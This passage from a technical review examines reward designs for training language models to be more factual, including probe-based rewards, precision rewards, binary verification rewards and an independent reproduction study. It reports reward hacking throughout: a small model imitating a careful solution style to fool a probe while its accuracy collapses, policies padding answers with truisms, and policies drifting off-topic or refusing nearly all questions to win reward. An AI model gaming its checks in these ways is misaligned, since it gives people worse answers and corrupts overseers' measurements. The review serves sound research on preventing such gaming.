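Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, because the policy doesn't need to know the right answer. The reward therefore favours corrections. If $p$ is the estimated probability that a correction succeeded and $q$ the estimated probability that a retraction was proper, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{correct}}=p,\qquad r_{\text{retract}}=0.65\,(q-\lambda),$$

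with $p$ and $q-\lambda$ both limited to values between 0.1 and 0.95. The number $\lambda$ starts at 0 and rises while retractions make up more than 40% of the attempts. With $\lambda=0$ and a near-certain retraction, a correction earns more only if $p$ is above 0.62. With $\lambda=0.3$, the threshold falls to about 0.455.

A copy of the model with its starting weights also judges every attempt. Unreadable or overlong text gets a reward of −0.2, and vague attempts get 0. A correction that is less specific than the original claim can get at most 0.65. The judge's prompt gives "the 1800s" as an example of an unacceptable replacement for the year of Marie Curie's birth.

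The table shows how the policy handled false claims that the monitor had caught, as judged by Gemini. The monitor consists of the two probes that locate and flag claims. The figures are averages over three training runs, with one attempt per claim and no corrections inserted into the answer.

| Training step | Fixed | Properly retracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% |
| 96 | 10% | 21% |
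| 360 | 17% | 36% |

By step 60, the policy already handled about as many errors properly as it did at the end of training, but almost entirely by retracting them. Further training replaced some of these retractions with corrections. Without the adjustment for retractions, the policy might have kept retracting errors, which is easier than correcting them.

The rewards also trained the policy not to defend claims, because maintaining a claim earns no reward. When the monitor flagged a true claim by mistake, the policy left the claim intact 37% of the time before training and about 0.1% of the time after.

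### What makes up the 58% reduction

The researchers tested RLFR on 999 held-out questions. The full system inserts each correction or retraction into the answer, and the policy continues writing from there. For each flagged claim, the system generates 32 attempts, takes the most common action and uses the attempt that the reward probe scores highest. Each number in the table is a reduction in percentage points of the untrained model's false claims.

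| System | Policy's own writing | Effect on later text | Repaired claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, corrections inserted | 0 | 25.9 | 5.0 | 30.9 |
| Trained, corrections not inserted | 10.0 | 0 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| Trained, corrections inserted | 10.0 | 34.7 | 11.8 | 56.6 |
| Same, best of 32 attempts | 10.0 | 35.4 | 12.5 | 58.0 |

The untrained model makes about 17.5 false claims per answer. The trained policy makes 15.8 on its own, which is the 10-point reduction. When the system leaves corrections in the text, the number falls to 9.6. The policy fixes or retracts 3.1 of these but wrongly challenges 0.9 true claims, which the researchers count as new errors. That leaves 7.4 errors per answer, 58% fewer than the untrained model makes.

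Without the probes, the trained policy gives only the 10-point reduction. That reduction is still notable because training never rewarded or penalised the original sentences. At step 60, the policy retracted half of the caught errors, but its own writing still contained as many false claims as before training.

More than half of the total also requires no training, since the untrained model reaches 31% with the same monitor and its own corrections. Most of this comes from the effect on later text, which Goodfire puts at 24.9 points, close to the 25.9 in the table. The untrained model fixed only 6% of the caught errors and properly retracted 15%, so supplying correct facts can't explain most of this effect. The model may avoid building on a claim it has just questioned, or signs of doubt in the text may make it more careful.

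### Evidence against avoidance

Two of the tests for avoidance described earlier gave reassuring results. Answers contained an average of 63.4 claims after training, compared with 63.6 before. Gemini rated the trained policy's answer better in 50.9% of about 1,000 pairs, based on accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity.

Both comparisons used answers without inserted corrections, so they cover only the 10-point reduction. In those answers, false claims fell from 27.6% to 24.9% of all claims. The claims that replaced them may be true or may be ones that Gemini could not verify. The researchers do not report these two groups separately for the test answers. The preference result has a margin of error of about three points, so it does not show that the answers became worse or better.

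With corrections inserted, answers contained 59.1 claims, 4.5 fewer than before training. False claims fell by 8, while other claims rose from 46 to about 49.5. Dropping claims at random could not have produced that rise. The inserted text also counts towards the length limit, which may explain part of the fall in total claims. The researchers do not report a preference test for answers with inserted corrections, although the system achieves its 58% with these answers. Readers might find an answer repeatedly interrupted by corrections harder to use, even if it is more accurate.

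### Fixed, retracted and missed claims

With corrections inserted, 85% of the monitor's flags were right, and it caught 56% of the false claims. Without them, the figures were 88% and 61%. The table shows what happened to the 9.6 false claims in an average answer from the full system.

| Outcome | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| The monitor missed it | 4.2 |
| The policy fixed it | 1.2 |
| The policy properly retracted it | 1.9 |
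| The policy responded but did not resolve it | 2.3 |

Of the errors the monitor caught, the policy fixed 22% and properly retracted 36%. A retraction warns the reader but doesn't supply the missing fact.

Some of the fixes are also less informative than the label "fixed" suggests. The researchers published 20 randomly chosen examples, and Gemini graded seven as fixed. In most of the seven, the policy replaced an invented detail with a general statement. It replaced an invented traffic accident, offered as an example of blood loss, with "severe blood loss from internal bleeding or dehydration". It replaced an invented book by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant with "a series of research papers in the 1980s". The first change is sensible because there was no real accident to name. The second avoids an error but doesn't name Valiant's famous 1984 paper, which would have helped the reader.

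Retractions can also remove true information. In one example, the policy invented details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case, and then suggested that the case did not exist. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction near the start derailed the rest of the answer. When a user asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, another real case, the policy said it had never heard of the case and kept retracting what it wrote next.

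### The shared grader and the cost of probes

Gemini labeled the probes' training data and also evaluated the results, using the same prompts and tools. As with BALTO's verifier, training can remove true claims that Gemini regularly rejects, and the evaluation will count this as an improvement. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but give no error rate. The evaluation is still partly independent of the reward, because Gemini searches the web when it grades, while the probes only read activations. A policy that scored well on the probes without becoming more factual would have done badly under Gemini.

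The researchers also tested whether Gemma could judge its own corrections by writing out a score. They sampled 256 attempts per flagged claim from the untrained model. Selecting among these with the probes fixed or properly retracted 34% of the caught errors, compared with 22% using Gemma's written scores. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written scores made the policy hallucinate more. RLFH also used the policy as its own judge, but gave it access to reference documents.

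The main argument for probes is their lower cost. The researchers estimate that 300 training steps with Gemini and web search as the judge would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees. The probe rewards cost $3,818 in computing, about 90 times less. These amounts are approximate, since Goodfire instead reports roughly $2,500 for all 360 steps.

Neither figure includes the cost of the labels. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price and with one search per request, this would cost nearly $58,000. With that cost included, the probes would be five to six times cheaper than Gemini for this one run, and the advantage would grow if researchers reused the probes in further runs.

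### A probe that failed as a reward

A Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, had the opposite result. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model 24 times smaller than Gemma 3 12B, on the arithmetic game Countdown. The model is given three or four numbers and must write an equation that uses each once to reach a target. Software can check the answer exactly, so any gap between the probe's score and real accuracy is easy to see.

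The probe takes the model's hidden state at the end of its reasoning, just before the answer, and predicts whether the answer will be correct. After ordinary reinforcement learning with the exact checker, the probe's AUROC was 0.98.

| Use of the probe | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 16 finished solutions | 54.9% | 67.0% |
| Only reward, starting from the model already trained with the checker | 57.2% | 32.1% |
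| Only reward, starting from the model before that training | 29.0% | 7.3% |
| Reward multiplied by the exact checker's score | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| Choosing four of eight solutions for each training update | 58.3% | 59.8% |

The 25-point loss in the second row is a fall in accuracy during training, while the 22-point loss in the third row is a fall in the accuracy of first answers on test problems, so the two are not directly comparable. The model in the second row lost 31 points when measured by first answers.

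In both runs, the average probe score rose to about 0.99 while accuracy fell. In the run that started from the less trained model, the policy learned to imitate the style of a careful solution. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted typical features of this style, such as "let me", "step by step" and numbered steps. At least three of them appeared in 15% of outputs from the model trained with the exact checker and in 100% of outputs after training on the probe. One such output used the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 to reach 84, although the target was 25.

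The last two rows of the table also use the probe in training, but the exact checker still determines whether a solution is right. In the fourth row, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.1, however highly the probe scores it. The small gains in these two rows were not statistically significant when the researchers counted only one output per problem, so the safer conclusion is that the collapse did not occur.

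### Why the outcomes might differ

Training the small model with the exact checker raised its first-answer accuracy from 29% to 55% in 100 steps, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why the same starting model fell to 7% with the probe as its reward. Stopping early doesn't explain why RLFR avoided this problem, because it trained for longer, 360 steps with far larger batches.

The probes' training data is a more likely explanation. Yeung and Ramaswamy point out that their probe was trained on solutions in which a structured style usually accompanied a correct answer. The training data had no contrasting set of wrong solutions in the same style, so the probe could rely on style. RLFR's correction probe was trained on about 489,000 graded corrections, of which 73% failed to fix the error. Many of these failures presumably sounded as confident as the successes, which would have made style a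 poor predictor of whether a correction worked.

RLFR also gave the policy less room to exploit the probe. Its probe scored a short response to one claim, and a language model gave little or no reward to unreadable, vague or overlong text. The arithmetic probe scored a whole solution, and no other check contributed to the reward. RLFR penalized drift from a reference model with a weight 20 times as large (0.02 compared with 0.001), though the two algorithms apply the penalty differently.

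Goodfire attributes part of its success to the frozen copy. Because the copy never changes, the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text. Yeung and Ramaswamy instead reloaded the model their probe ran on from the latest checkpoint in each round, so its activations could drift from those the probe had been trained on. Freezing that model would probably not have prevented the failure by itself, because a frozen copy would have processed the same stock phrases. Optimising against a probe may also make the probe less useful as a monitor.

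Neither project varied these design choices one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Training the arithmetic model with a frozen copy, or running RLFR without its language-model checks, would help separate the effects.

The RLFR paper suggests using a more compute-intensive verifier when a probe has low confidence. This could correct doubtful verdicts with a moderate amount of compute, but it would not have prevented the failure of the arithmetic runs, where the probe gave most wrong solutions scores near 0.99 by the end. To catch such errors, the verifier would also have to check a random sample of the cases in which the probe had high confidence.

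## What models learned when rewarded for factual precision

Local rewards justify the extra effort only if they outperform a well-designed single score for the whole answer. Two projects built whole-answer scores from claim checks and measured reward hacking by using a language model to judge whether the trained policy's answers were still good. Chen and colleagues at Meta used a graded score, while a group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, led by a different Chen, gave each answer either 1 or 0.

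### The three terms of the Meta reward

The policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, writes out its reasoning and then an answer. A response without this format earns −1. For any other response, a fast version of VeriScore counts the claims in the answer, $T$, and the supported ones, $F$, and the reward is

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[y\succ y_{\text{ref}}].$$

The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second rewards detail, though each additional supported claim adds less. The third adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's. During training, the judge is the untrained Llama, which first writes its own answer and then compares the two. VeriScore doesn't check the reasoning, so false statements there don't lower the reward.

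The added 1 already favours longer answers. A single supported claim earns 1/2, four earn 4/5 and nineteen earn 19/20, although all three answers have perfect precision. A further claim that is true with probability $p$ raises the expected value of the term when

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2}>\frac{F}{T+1},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{F}{T+1}.$$

Adding 1 to the denominator lowers the threshold for the Curie answer from 93% under plain precision to 14/16, or 87.5%. For the policy that can make three claims with probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, expected plain precision is highest when it states only the first. With the added 1, the expected rewards for one, two and three claims are 0.495, 0.630 and 0.623, so the policy does best by stating the first two.

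This protection against one-sentence answers weakens as answers get longer. If 28 of 40 claims are supported, adding ten more at the same 70% precision raises the term only from 0.683 to 0.686. Padding the answer with ten claims that are certain to be true raises it to 0.745.

### Better counts and worse answers

Llama 4 generated 7,000 factual questions for training. For each of 3,000 questions, the researchers sampled ten answers from the untrained model and fine-tuned it on the most precise one. Then they ran GRPO on the rest, with four answers per question, and repeated this with different weights. The results are averages over six sets of test questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

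| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
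| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision alone made more supported claims than the untrained model and fewer than half as many unsupported ones, but GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers. Adding the detail term further increased precision and the number of supported claims but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. When the researchers read these answers, they found general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

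In the table, the model rewarded for precision alone and the model rewarded for both precision and relevance differ by one supported claim and less than one unsupported claim per answer, yet their win rates differ by 11 points. The claim counts could not show whether a model had drifted off the question.

The eight extra supported claims at $\lambda=0.01$ are surprising, because so small a detail bonus should hardly have produced them. When 30 of 40 claims are supported, adding another supported claim raises the precision term by 0.0064 and the weighted detail term by only 0.0003. The researchers report no repeated runs, so some of the differences between rows may be chance. At $\lambda=0.1$ the detail bonus is ten times larger, and the relevance bonus no longer kept the win rate above 50%. The main model uses precision and relevance, with $\lambda$ set to 0.

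### Why a small relevance bonus helped

The answer about Leon Wildes described earlier came from one of the Meta researchers' early experiments. It turned into a lecture on immigration law and left out his defence of John Lennon against deportation, which had made him well known.

Suppose an answer that lectures on immigration law contains 31 true claims, of which one is about Wildes. The first term of its reward is 31/32, or 0.97. A real attempt at a biography, with six true claims and four false ones, gets 6/11, or 0.55. The relevance bonus can add only 0.1, which is far too little for the biography to get a higher reward than the lecture.

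The bonus can still steer training, because GRPO compares answers to the same question. If four answers about Wildes have precision scores within ten points of each other, the bonus determines which ones gain probability. The policy may then never sample a whole lecture. This protection depends on where training starts, and the bonus would not necessarily correct a policy that already drifts.

### What the win rate measures

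GPT-4o's preferences are a poor guide to accuracy. The Meta researchers also compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model. GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers 68.0% of the time, although their precision was 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5's. QwQ's answers contained more supported claims and many more unsupported ones, so GPT-4o may have counted invented details as thoroughness.

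A fall in the win rate can therefore partly mean that a model has stopped inventing impressive details. This would make the 43.5% for precision alone look worse than it is, but it cannot explain why the relevance run scored 11 points higher with nearly the same number of unsupported claims. The main model's average of 54.4% also depends heavily on two of the six sets, LongFact (65.2%) and biographies (59.8%). On the other four, it scores between 47.1% and 52.8%, about level with the untrained model.

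In one published pair of answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model dated the hospital to 1738 and named a founder. The trained model gave the correct year, 1736, and added the street address, so training can correct errors. But the trained model also dropped the true detail that Bellevue is a Level I trauma center, even though its reasoning had just called the hospital a major trauma center. Its answer gave the founding year and the address twice and included the truism that the hospital is "equipped to handle emergency situations". VeriScore can credit such repetitions and truisms as supported claims.

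### Preference pairs chosen by precision

The same project tried DPO with whole answers. For each of the 4,000 questions, the researchers sampled ten answers and chose the pair with the largest gap in precision. The gap had to exceed ten percentage points, and the two answers had to be within 10% of each other in length. More precise answers tend to be shorter, so without the length rule the model would have learned to write less. About 3,700 pairs remained.

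| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO on precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO on precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO nearly matched GRPO's precision, but GPT-4o preferred its answers in only 37.8% of comparisons, 16.6 points below GRPO. The Meta researchers attribute this gap to both their reward and online training, in which the policy learns from answers it has just written. However, the DPO pairs were chosen without regard to relevance, so GRPO trained on precision alone is a fairer comparison. DPO trails that version by 5.7 points, which reflects online training and any other differences between the runs. The relevance term accounts for the other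 10.9 points. Matching the lengths of the answers in each pair stopped DPO from shortening its answers, but they still got worse in other ways.

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly half of the main model's total gain in precision but reduced the number of supported claims by a quarter. GRPO then raised that number well above its original level.

### How independent the evaluation was

Llama 3.3 70B extracted and verified the claims during training, while the evaluation used the original VeriScore, with two smaller models that its developers had fine-tuned for these tasks. The judge also changed, from Llama 3.1 8B in training to GPT-4o in the evaluation. But both versions of VeriScore follow the same procedure, so they miss many of the same problems.

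The researchers list the lack of human verification as a limitation, citing a cost of about \$4 per answer. Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the gains in an independent rerun that used 11% of the training steps.

### One error and the reward is zero

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, argue that rewarding every small rise in the share of supported claims invites reward hacking, because the policy can produce such rises by changing its style. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Padding an answer therefore doesn't raise its reward, whether or not the answer contains a contradiction.

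Before training, the researchers chose real user questions and saved up to ten web pages for each. During training, software picks the eight passages most similar to the policy's answer. Qwen3-32B checks the complete answer against them and gives one verdict. This avoids claim extraction and is two to four times faster than a check based on VeriScore.

Binary RAR instructs its verifier not to count omissions as errors, and to accept a statement missing from the documents as long as nothing in them contradicts it. VeriScore instead treats unconfirmed claims like false ones. Binary RAR therefore avoids penalising true but obscure details, but it also lets through fabrications that the saved pages don't cover.

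The reward is itself biased towards short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true and the verifier catches every error, an answer with 10 claims earns the reward 60% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. Adding a claim never raises the chance of a reward, however confident the policy is. For short questions, a correct answer and "I don't know" both earn 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so abstaining is never worse than answering.

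What keeps facts in the answer is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a reward $r$ and a drift penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

All answers with a reward of 1 have the same exponential factor, so training ideally preserves their relative probabilities. At the weights used here, 0.001 and 0.003, answers with a reward of 0 almost disappear. The ideal result is therefore the starting model with its contradicted answers filtered out. If the starting model gave the right answer to a question ten times as often as "I don't know", the trained model would too. However, this filter passes short biographies more often than long ones, and real training only approximates the ideal.

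An experiment with the drift penalty confirmed the risk of overly short, uninformative answers. The policy wrote them at a weight of 0.001 but stayed informative at 0.003. The main Qwen3-4B run used 0.003 and the main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001, so a safe weight may depend on the model.

### Long answers

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The second and third columns show the percentage of false or unsupported claims in biographies and in answers to WildHallucination, a set of questions about real people, places and things. AlpacaEval measures a judge's preference for answers to general instructions, adjusted for answer length.

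| Training | Biographies | WildHallucination | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, judge's rating of overall quality | 80.4 | 50.3 | 55.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 53.9 |

A reward for overall quality alone increased hallucination, which again shows how poorly such judges detect false details. VeriScore and Binary RAR reduced hallucination by similar amounts, but the VeriScore model lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval. In the researchers' published example, the VeriScore model wrote smoother, more general text, while the Binary RAR model gave structured, specific advice. The loss was smaller for Qwen3-4B, whose AlpacaEval score fell from 41.7 to 38.4 with VeriScore and rose to 43.0 with Binary RAR.

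The comparison does not settle whether Binary RAR is better than the Meta reward. In the Meta ablation, quality fell when the relevance term was removed, and Chen, Asai and colleagues, who saw a similar loss with their VeriScore baseline, describe no such term in it. They also stopped training when the score on any test of general ability had fallen by more than 10%. This rule partly explains Binary RAR's stable scores, although the VeriScore run ended after half as many steps and still lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score.

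The claim counts for biographies are more informative than the rates. After Binary RAR, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Dropping claims at random would have left only about four correct ones, so the policy was very selective in dropping weak claims. The evaluation used other models and marked unsupported claims as false, so it would have penalised invented claims even if the saved pages did not contradict them. The policy deleted claims rather than correcting them, but most of those it deleted were wrong. The counts do not show whether the remaining claims are as specific or important as the original ones.

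### Short answers and abstention

In a second set of tests, the researchers prompted the model to say "I don't know" when unsure. These tests included PopQA, which asks about entities of varying fame, and GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. The researchers report the share of wrong answers and the accuracy on attempted questions, which together determine the shares of correct answers and "I don't know" responses.

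| Qwen3-8B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after Binary RAR | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before training | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after Binary RAR | 44% | 28% | 28% |

On PopQA, the policy lost about one correct answer for every 18 wrong ones it avoided. On GPQA, it lost about one for every five. Both are large improvements under the common scoring scheme of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

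When a different prompt required an answer, accuracy was almost the same as before training (20.6% compared with 20.2% on PopQA, and 48.8% compared with 48.2% on GPQA). The policy had neither forgotten facts nor learned new ones, and its gain came from choosing better when to answer. The reward does not distinguish sensible abstention from constant abstention, so the drift penalty and the choice of when to stop training also mattered here.

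### Coarse verdicts and dense rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues call VeriScore a dense reward, meaning that its score is graded. Both of their rewards give every token of an answer the same advantage. Their experiment therefore concerns how finely to grade an answer. It does not test whether a penalty should apply to the whole answer or only to the false tokens, such as a wrong year.

Their other ablations also leave it unclear how much the coarse scale contributed. A yes-or-no VeriScore reward, with a threshold at half of the claims, still reduced answer quality. But a flawed answer can pass this lenient threshold through padding, which is impossible when a single error sets the reward to 0. Rewarding the share of claims that no document contradicted led the policy to add correct but less relevant statements. Using the same verifier's rating from 0 to 10 as the reward led the policy to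 adopt styles that the verifier rated highly. The researchers conclude that a reward needs both a verdict on the whole answer and a binary scale, but they did not test a VeriScore reward that requires every claim to pass.

Among their baselines for BALTO, Li and colleagues compared two rewards for training Qwen3-8B with GRPO. Rewarding the share of correct claims made the model more faithful and more informative on all three benchmarks than rewarding only answers with no rejected claims. Their verifier rejects claims that the documents don't mention as well as claims they contradict, which makes it much harder to produce an answer that passes. An all-or-nothing reward probably works best when errors are rare enough, or the verifier lenient enough, for some of the sampled answers to pass.

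The argument for dense rewards is that a binary reward of 0 penalises the true sentences in a flawed answer along with the false ones. BALTO's token labels avoid this and keep Binary RAR's main advantage, which is that padding an error-free answer earns no extra reward. No published experiment has compared the two methods directly.

*Only Say What You Know* compared Binary RAR with a VeriScore reward that included detail and relevance. On each of four models, the two rewards produced VeriScore F1 scores within 0.7 points of each other, averaged over five benchmarks. Both raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, from 61.5 to 68.0 and 68.1. Neither helped Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3-8B stayed at about 65.6. This F1 ignores relevance, so it could not have reflected the loss of quality that separated the rewards on AlpacaEval. Removing most false claims from biographies while keeping the correct ones should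 still have raised F1 clearly, but with Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B's F1 on biographies rose only from 39.90 to 40.05. The original result may therefore depend on details of the training.

### When the reward counts only what an answer covers

Rewarding content without checking accuracy fails in the opposite way, by making answers too long. Some training methods score an answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with such a reward. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the answers became almost four times as long, and a judge preferred them to the untrained model's in only 3.1% of comparisons. In one answer about allergies, the model repeatedly wrote "Stay well!", signed off as Qwen and started again.

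Their reward, FORK, adds a precision term. A language model splits the answer into sentences and marks each one as factually correct or not. Each point of the rubric also has one credit, which the sentences that address it share equally, so repeating a point earns nothing extra. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the reward combines it with coverage in a weighted harmonic mean:

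$$r=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{precision}\times\text{coverage}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision}+\text{coverage}}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the weight on coverage and is unrelated to the drift penalty. Adding the sentence "Chemistry is a science" would raise the first term of the Meta reward, but it would lower FORK's precision unless the rubric includes that fact.

| Medical test questions | Coverage | Precision | Length relative to untrained | Win rate |
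|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Coverage reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| FORK, $\beta=1$ | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

FORK kept most of the added coverage without the clutter, but it did not make the model more accurate than it was before training. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judge rated factual correctness at 4.90 before training, 3.77 after training on coverage alone and 4.81 after FORK. The language model that checks correctness during training uses no search results, so it can penalise only errors it can detect from its own knowledge.

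## A 2026 reproduction of factuality training methods

The researchers who designed these methods measured most of the gains described so far, using their own choice of model, questions and checker. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an independent test of five methods. They first tried to repeat each result in its original setup, then used each method to train the same model and ran the same tests. They did not fully reproduce any of the results, and in the shared tests no method substantially improved on the model's performance before this training.

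Two of the methods learn from answers collected and labelled before training. *FLAME* (Lin) fine-tunes a model partly on its own answers to factual questions, then applies DPO to pairs of answers ranked by factual precision. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels both whole answers and single sentences as good or bad, and collects new answers between rounds of training.

FactGRPO, KnowRL and FAITH use reinforcement learning. FactGRPO, the study's name for a method by Chen and colleagues at Meta, rewards precision and relevance. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewards a reasoning model for correct answers, for refusals and for supported facts in its reasoning. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on short questions and adds a note to each prompt about how well the model seems to know the answer.

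### Reruns in the original setups

The table compares the published gains with those of the reruns, in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

| Method and measure | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography FActScore, compared with ordinary fine-tuning and DPO | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, win rate against the same ordinary model | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, $F_1@100$, released Llama 3 8B model | +7.3 | +2.7 |
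| FactAlign, $F_1@100$, retrained Gemma 2B | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | +2.6 | +3.7 |
| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FactGRPO, precision on general factual instructions | +19.5 | +2.8 |
| FAITH, precision gained from PPO | +1.2 | +0.3 |

In the rerun, FLAME's advantage in factuality was about half its published size. Its DPO stage slightly lowered the factuality score, from 54.6 to 54.2, while ordinary DPO lowered it from 53.9 to 51.6. Lin also reported that the model kept its ability to follow instructions, but the rerun's win rate of 37.7% does not support this. The original reward models are not public, so the rerun used substitutes, which may have contributed to the gap between its results and the published ones.

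The released FactAlign model gives the best evidence of a real improvement. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0, so the gain did not come from shorter answers. The retrained version got worse, but Amatya and colleagues trained it without the general preference data used in the original method. Huang and Chen also found a small loss without those data. Huang and Chen's large published gain on Gemma came mainly from longer answers. The number of claims doubled from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%.

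The reproduction found the same gain for KnowRL, but the gain is misleading because the measure ignores refusals. Of 500 SimpleQA questions, the starting model attempted 449 and got nine right, while the released KnowRL model attempted 35 and got two right. The paper by Ren and colleagues reports a smaller shift toward refusals. After training, their 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, so its correct answers stayed at about 1.7%.

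The reward explains why. A correct answer earns 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1, so a policy that is right with probability $p$ should answer only when

$$2p-(1-p)>1,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{2}{3}.$$

On SimpleQA, these small models are almost never that likely to be right. In four of the study's five training runs, the policy was refusing 97% to 100% of the training questions by the end. The fifth run, which combined preliminary fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, refused only 0.2%. Its average reward was about −0.64, well below what constant refusal would have earned. It kept answering only because training had not reached that higher-reward behaviour.

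The FactGRPO result is weak evidence of how the method performs at full scale. The rerun used 400 training steps, 11% of the published number, and trained a small adapter instead of the whole model. Precision rose slightly, but supported claims per biography fell from 12.1 to 10.9.

For FAITH, the PPO stage helped on two of four datasets. The rerun omitted a final stage that corrects answers with retrieved passages, because the training data for that stage were not available at the time. Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about differences between the teams' papers and released code. Only Dong and colleagues had replied by the time of writing. They supplied the missing data and confirmed that they had lost the Llama 3 settings for the final stage.

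### One model and one set of tests

In the common comparison, every method started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained adapters of the same size. The tests, claim verifier, short-answer grader and way of generating text were also the same. Each method kept its own kind of training data and most of its own settings.

The short tests were 1,000 SimpleQA questions and the 817 TruthfulQA questions. The long tests were 495 biographies and 253 factual instructions from Alpaca-Fact, scored with VeriScore. The claim columns show supported and unsupported claims per answer.

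| Training | SimpleQA, correct / wrong / declined | TruthfulQA, correct | Biography claims | Alpaca-Fact claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% / 15.4% / 81.2% | 41.6% | 12.0 / 15.6 | 19.9 / 9.5 |
| FLAME | 3.2% / 11.7% / 85.1% | 42.4% | 10.6 / 12.9 | 18.2 / 8.4 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% / 15.5% / 81.3% | 43.5% | 11.7 / 15.4 | 18.1 / 10.0 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% / 14.6% / 82.2% | 40.3% | 11.3 / 18.5 | 20.8 / 12.3 |
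| FactGRPO | 5.2% / 53.4% / 41.4% | 23.1% | 10.1 / 15.3 | 17.6 / 7.8 |
| FAITH | 4.9% / 95.1% / 0% | 17.0% | 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.0 |

No method both increased supported claims and reduced unsupported ones on either long-form test. On SimpleQA, FactGRPO produced 18 more correct answers but also 380 more wrong ones. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4%, but its answers were only about three words long.

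These results are only weak evidence against the rewards, because training with them hardly changed the models. Most of the methods begin with supervised fine-tuning, and that stage alone lowered TruthfulQA accuracy to 23.6% for FactGRPO and 16.5% for FAITH. Training with the rewards then changed accuracy on the short tests by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1 on the long tests by less than 3 points.

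The training budgets were also smaller than in the original papers, and Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once. FLAME's fine-tuning data came from an earlier rerun with Llama 2 70B, so the smaller model learned from another model's answers, which FLAME is meant to avoid. Larger models or longer training could give different results.

### Why the rewards do not fit long answers

FAITH samples six answers to each training question. It treats the question as known if at least one answer matches the reference, and the model as honest if all six have the same meaning. The resulting state goes into the prompt and also into the reward:

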